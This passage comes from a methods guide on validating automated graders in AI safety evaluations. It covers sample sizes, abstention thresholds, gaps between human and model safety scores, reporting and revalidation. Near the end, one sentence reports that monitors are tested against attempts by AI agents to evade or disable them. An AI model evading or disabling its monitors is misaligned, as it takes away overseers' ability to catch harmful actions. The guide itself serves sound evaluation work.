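Given these costs, the tester in the toothache evaluation should have experts read all 160 flagged responses and leave the 1,840 unflagged ones alone. But this advice relies on the 0.4% figure, which is an estimate from an older sample, so the tester should check it by having the experts also read a random 300 of the unflagged responses. It's best to shuffle all 460 together so that the experts can't tell which ones the grader flagged.

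Suppose the experts confirm 64 of the flags and find nothing harmful in the 300. If a share q of the unflagged responses were harmful, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives a q of about 1%. The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of responses read, which statisticians call the rule of three, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. At 95% confidence, then, up to 1% of the unflagged responses, or 18, may still be harmful. (The experts have read about a sixth of the group, and an exact calculation that allows for this gives 16.)

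The next table shows how the conclusion would change if the experts found something. The last column adds the 64 confirmed flags.

| Harmful responses among the 300 | Upper limit for unflagged responses | Number out of 1,840 | Upper limit for all 2,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 29 | 4.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 38 | 5.1% |

With no harmful responses in the sample, between 3.2% and 4.1% of these 2,000 responses are harmful. For prompts like these in general, the interval must also account for chance variation in which prompts were drawn. The Bayesian version of the chain rule gives about 2.7% to 4.6%, so the claim "fewer than 5%" now holds. That claim no longer depends on a sensitivity measured elsewhere, which was its weakness when experts read only the flagged responses.

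The calculation assumes that the experts recognise every harmful response they review. If they catch only 90% of them, the limit rises from 18 to 20.

The rule of three also shows why most teams can't verify that they meet very low thresholds. To support a claim that fewer than one unflagged response in 10,000 is harmful, experts would have to read 30,000 unflagged responses and find no harmful ones.

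### Graders that abstain

A grader can abstain when it is uncertain and leave those cases to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a way to set the uncertainty threshold for abstaining. Its graders judged whether answers to factual questions were correct, so the method has not yet been shown to work for judging harm.

The grader's uncertainty is the entropy of its probabilities for "true" and "false". It is highest when both are 50% and close to zero when one is near 100%. The tester runs the grader on a set of labelled answers and tries different uncertainty cutoffs. For each cutoff, the tester counts the verdicts the grader would give and how many of them are wrong, then calculates a 95% upper limit on the error rate using the exact Clopper-Pearson method for proportions. The tester chooses the loosest cutoff whose upper limit is below the target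 error rate.

Suppose the target is 5% and a cutoff lets the grader give 200 verdicts. If four are wrong, the upper limit is 4.5% and the cutoff passes. If five are wrong, the limit is 5.2% and the tester has to choose a stricter cutoff. No cutoff can pass with fewer than 59 verdicts, even if all of them are right.

Badshah and colleagues add a second attempt. When the grader is too uncertain, a program searches the web with the original question, and the grader judges again with the top three results in its prompt. If the grader is still too uncertain by a separate cutoff, it abstains.

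For any fixed pair of cutoffs, the calculated limit holds with 95% confidence if the labelled answers and the later ones are independent draws from the same source. The guarantee weakens when the tester searches for the best pair on the same labels, because some pairs will look good by luck. The paper's stricter version divides the 5% risk by the number of pairs tried. With 1,000 labelled answers there could be a million pairs, so the grader would need at least 328 error-free verdicts to meet a 5% error target, instead of 59.

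The researchers tested four small graders on answers from two models, using 2,000 questions from each of four public sets. They repeated every test 100 times, each time using a random half of the questions to set the cutoffs. Average error stayed at or below the target in every configuration, but an average doesn't show how many of the 100 repeats stayed below the target, which is what the guarantee concerns. To keep error down, the graders abstained on some answers. The table gives the share of answers on which Qwen3-14B reached a verdict when it judged Qwen3-8B.

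| Question set | 5% target | 10% target | 15% target | 20% target | 20% target, no web search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 21% | 78% | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| PopQA | 19% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| HotpotQA | 2% | 26% | 64% | 86% | 35% |
| NQ-Open | 0% | 5% | 56% | 81% | 14% |

At a 5% target, people would have to judge about four fifths of the answers on the easier sets and nearly all of them on the harder ones. The 100% figures are less impressive than they look, because the grader with web search had an error rate of 14% on TriviaQA before it abstained on anything, which was already below a 20% target.

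Most of the labels came from another model, which compared each answer with a published one, so the guarantee covers agreement with that model. On NQ-Open at the 15% target, switching to labels based on exact match with the published answer cut the share of verdicts from 56% to zero.

A tester who wants to use the method on harmful responses has a more serious problem, because the error rate counts misses and false alarms together. If 3.5% of responses are harmful, a grader that confidently calls every response harmless has an error rate of 3.5%. Given a thousand labels, it would probably meet a 5% target without ever abstaining, yet it would miss every harmful response. The tester should set a separate, much lower limit on the error rate for "harmless" verdicts. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of 0.5% takes about 600 labelled "harmless" verdicts with no misses.

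The reported rate also has to include the abstentions. Badshah and colleagues leave them out and don't implement the human review. In Wan and colleagues' data, dropping the responses on which the evaluators disagreed would lower the harmful rate from 4.6% to 1.0%.

### Why safety scores need their own validation

A grader can agree with people on most of what it scores and still be far off on safety. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human annotators on 242 customer-service conversations with voice agents, about half in retail and half in telecoms. Three trained annotators scored each conversation using the same rubric definitions as the models.

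The researchers divided the average human score on each measure by the average model score, so 1 means that the averages match.

| Measure | Telecoms | Retail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Turn efficiency | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| User experience | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Irreversible action safety | 4.0 to 6.1 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Safety recall | 3.1 to 5.6 | 1.1 to 1.6 |

On telecoms calls, human safety scores were three to six times the models' scores. Singh and colleagues interpret this as people recording far more safety events than either model did. All three annotators gave high scores, so the gap wasn't due to one unusual annotator. The two models mostly gave similar scores, so a tester who compared only the models would have seen little cause for concern.

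The gap was much smaller in retail, so no single adjustment would correct both domains. Someone who validated the grader on retail calls and then used it on telecoms would have badly underestimated the gap there.

These are ratios of averages, so even a ratio of 1 doesn't show that people and models agreed about individual conversations. The human scores also need checking, because one annotator's average safety recall on telecoms calls was 1.04, and recall can't normally exceed 1. Still, the safety scores were among the least trustworthy automated scores on telecoms calls, and a team validating by overall agreement could easily have missed that. Each case took an annotator roughly half an hour, so labelling all 242 three times would take about 360 hours. A team with less time could start with the safety measures.

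### What to report

The evaluation report should include enough detail for a reader to redo the correction and disagree with it. The next table shows a completed entry for the toothache evaluation. The split by style is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 5% of answers to prompts like these are harmful |
| Grader | Model name, exact version, settings and date of the run |
| Prompt, rubric and cutoff | Full text, including the rule about warnings |
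| Validation sample | All 160 flagged responses and a random 300 of the 1,840 unflagged; two pharmacists, who did not see the verdicts; the agreement between them |
| Errors by group | Experts confirmed 50 of 90 flags on direct answers and 14 of 70 on long refusals; no misses in the 300 |
| Raw and corrected rates | 8.0% flagged, 3.2% confirmed; 95% interval for the true rate, 2.7% to 4.6% |
| Untested conditions | Doses for children, follow-up questions, other languages, users who try to deceive the model |

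Much of this matches what Anthropic asked of developers in November 2026. Ryan reports that developers should validate their graders, state the statistical uncertainty, and document configurations so that others can reproduce the result. In its guidance on wellbeing evaluations, Anthropic also asks for results by severity and for rates of both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. The toothache report should add these figures.

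Under that guidance, evaluators should report the grader's agreement with experts. The report should also give the four counts for each model and style where the sample allows. According to Business Standard, Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation. When a test is scored this way, the report should give the grader's error rates per conversation, because false alarms add up over several replies as they do over repeated tries.

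Two other documents cover the whole evaluation, including the grader. Researchers proposed the STREAM reporting standard in 2025, initially for chemical and biological tests. NIST, the US standards agency, issued draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026.

A report can describe its method completely and still not explain why the results support its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers publish often strong results on dangerous capabilities and usually don't explain why those results indicate safety. One remedy is to write down, before the run, which result would change the decision. For the toothache evaluation, that could be two or more harmful responses among the 300.

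The list of untested conditions is easy to neglect because it contains no results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about settings that weren't tested. If the list states that the toothache prompts never mention children, readers won't take the 4.6% as a limit for parents' questions.

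### Changes that call for revalidation

Badshah and colleagues state that any change to the task, the model under test or the grader breaks the assumption behind their guarantee and requires new calibration. These changes also undermine an ordinary validation, but the work needed afterwards depends on what changed.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the grader, or the tester edits its prompt or cutoff | The grader's error rates | Regrade stored responses that already have human labels |
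| The definition of harm changes | The human labels as well | Have experts relabel, then regrade |
| A new model or version comes under test | Error rates on its responses | Label a sample of its outputs |
| New topics, languages or attacks | Error rates under those conditions | Label a sample from each |
| Harm becomes rarer or more common | Precision, and any limit on pooled errors | Recalculate, and read a fresh sample of flags |

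The last change is easy to overlook because the grader itself stays the same. If the share of harmful toothache responses falls from 3.5% to 0.5%, the grader's precision falls from 40% to about 8%, and reading every flag may no longer be worth the effort.

Regrading stored responses takes little effort, but it can miss changes. If an update changes none of the verdicts on 300 stored responses, it could still, by the rule of three, change up to 1% of verdicts on similar material. If that 1% were all new false alarms, the toothache rate would rise from 8% to 9%. The stored set should also contain plenty of harmful responses, including some that earlier graders missed. Business Standard reports that OpenAI similarly tests its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them.

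Revalidation sometimes reveals no important change. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches for two of the question sets about three months later. The old and new results shared fewer than half their pages, but the average error rate with the original cutoffs stayed below every target. The grader, questions and answers were unchanged, so the test provides little evidence about whether the cutoffs would still work with a new model.
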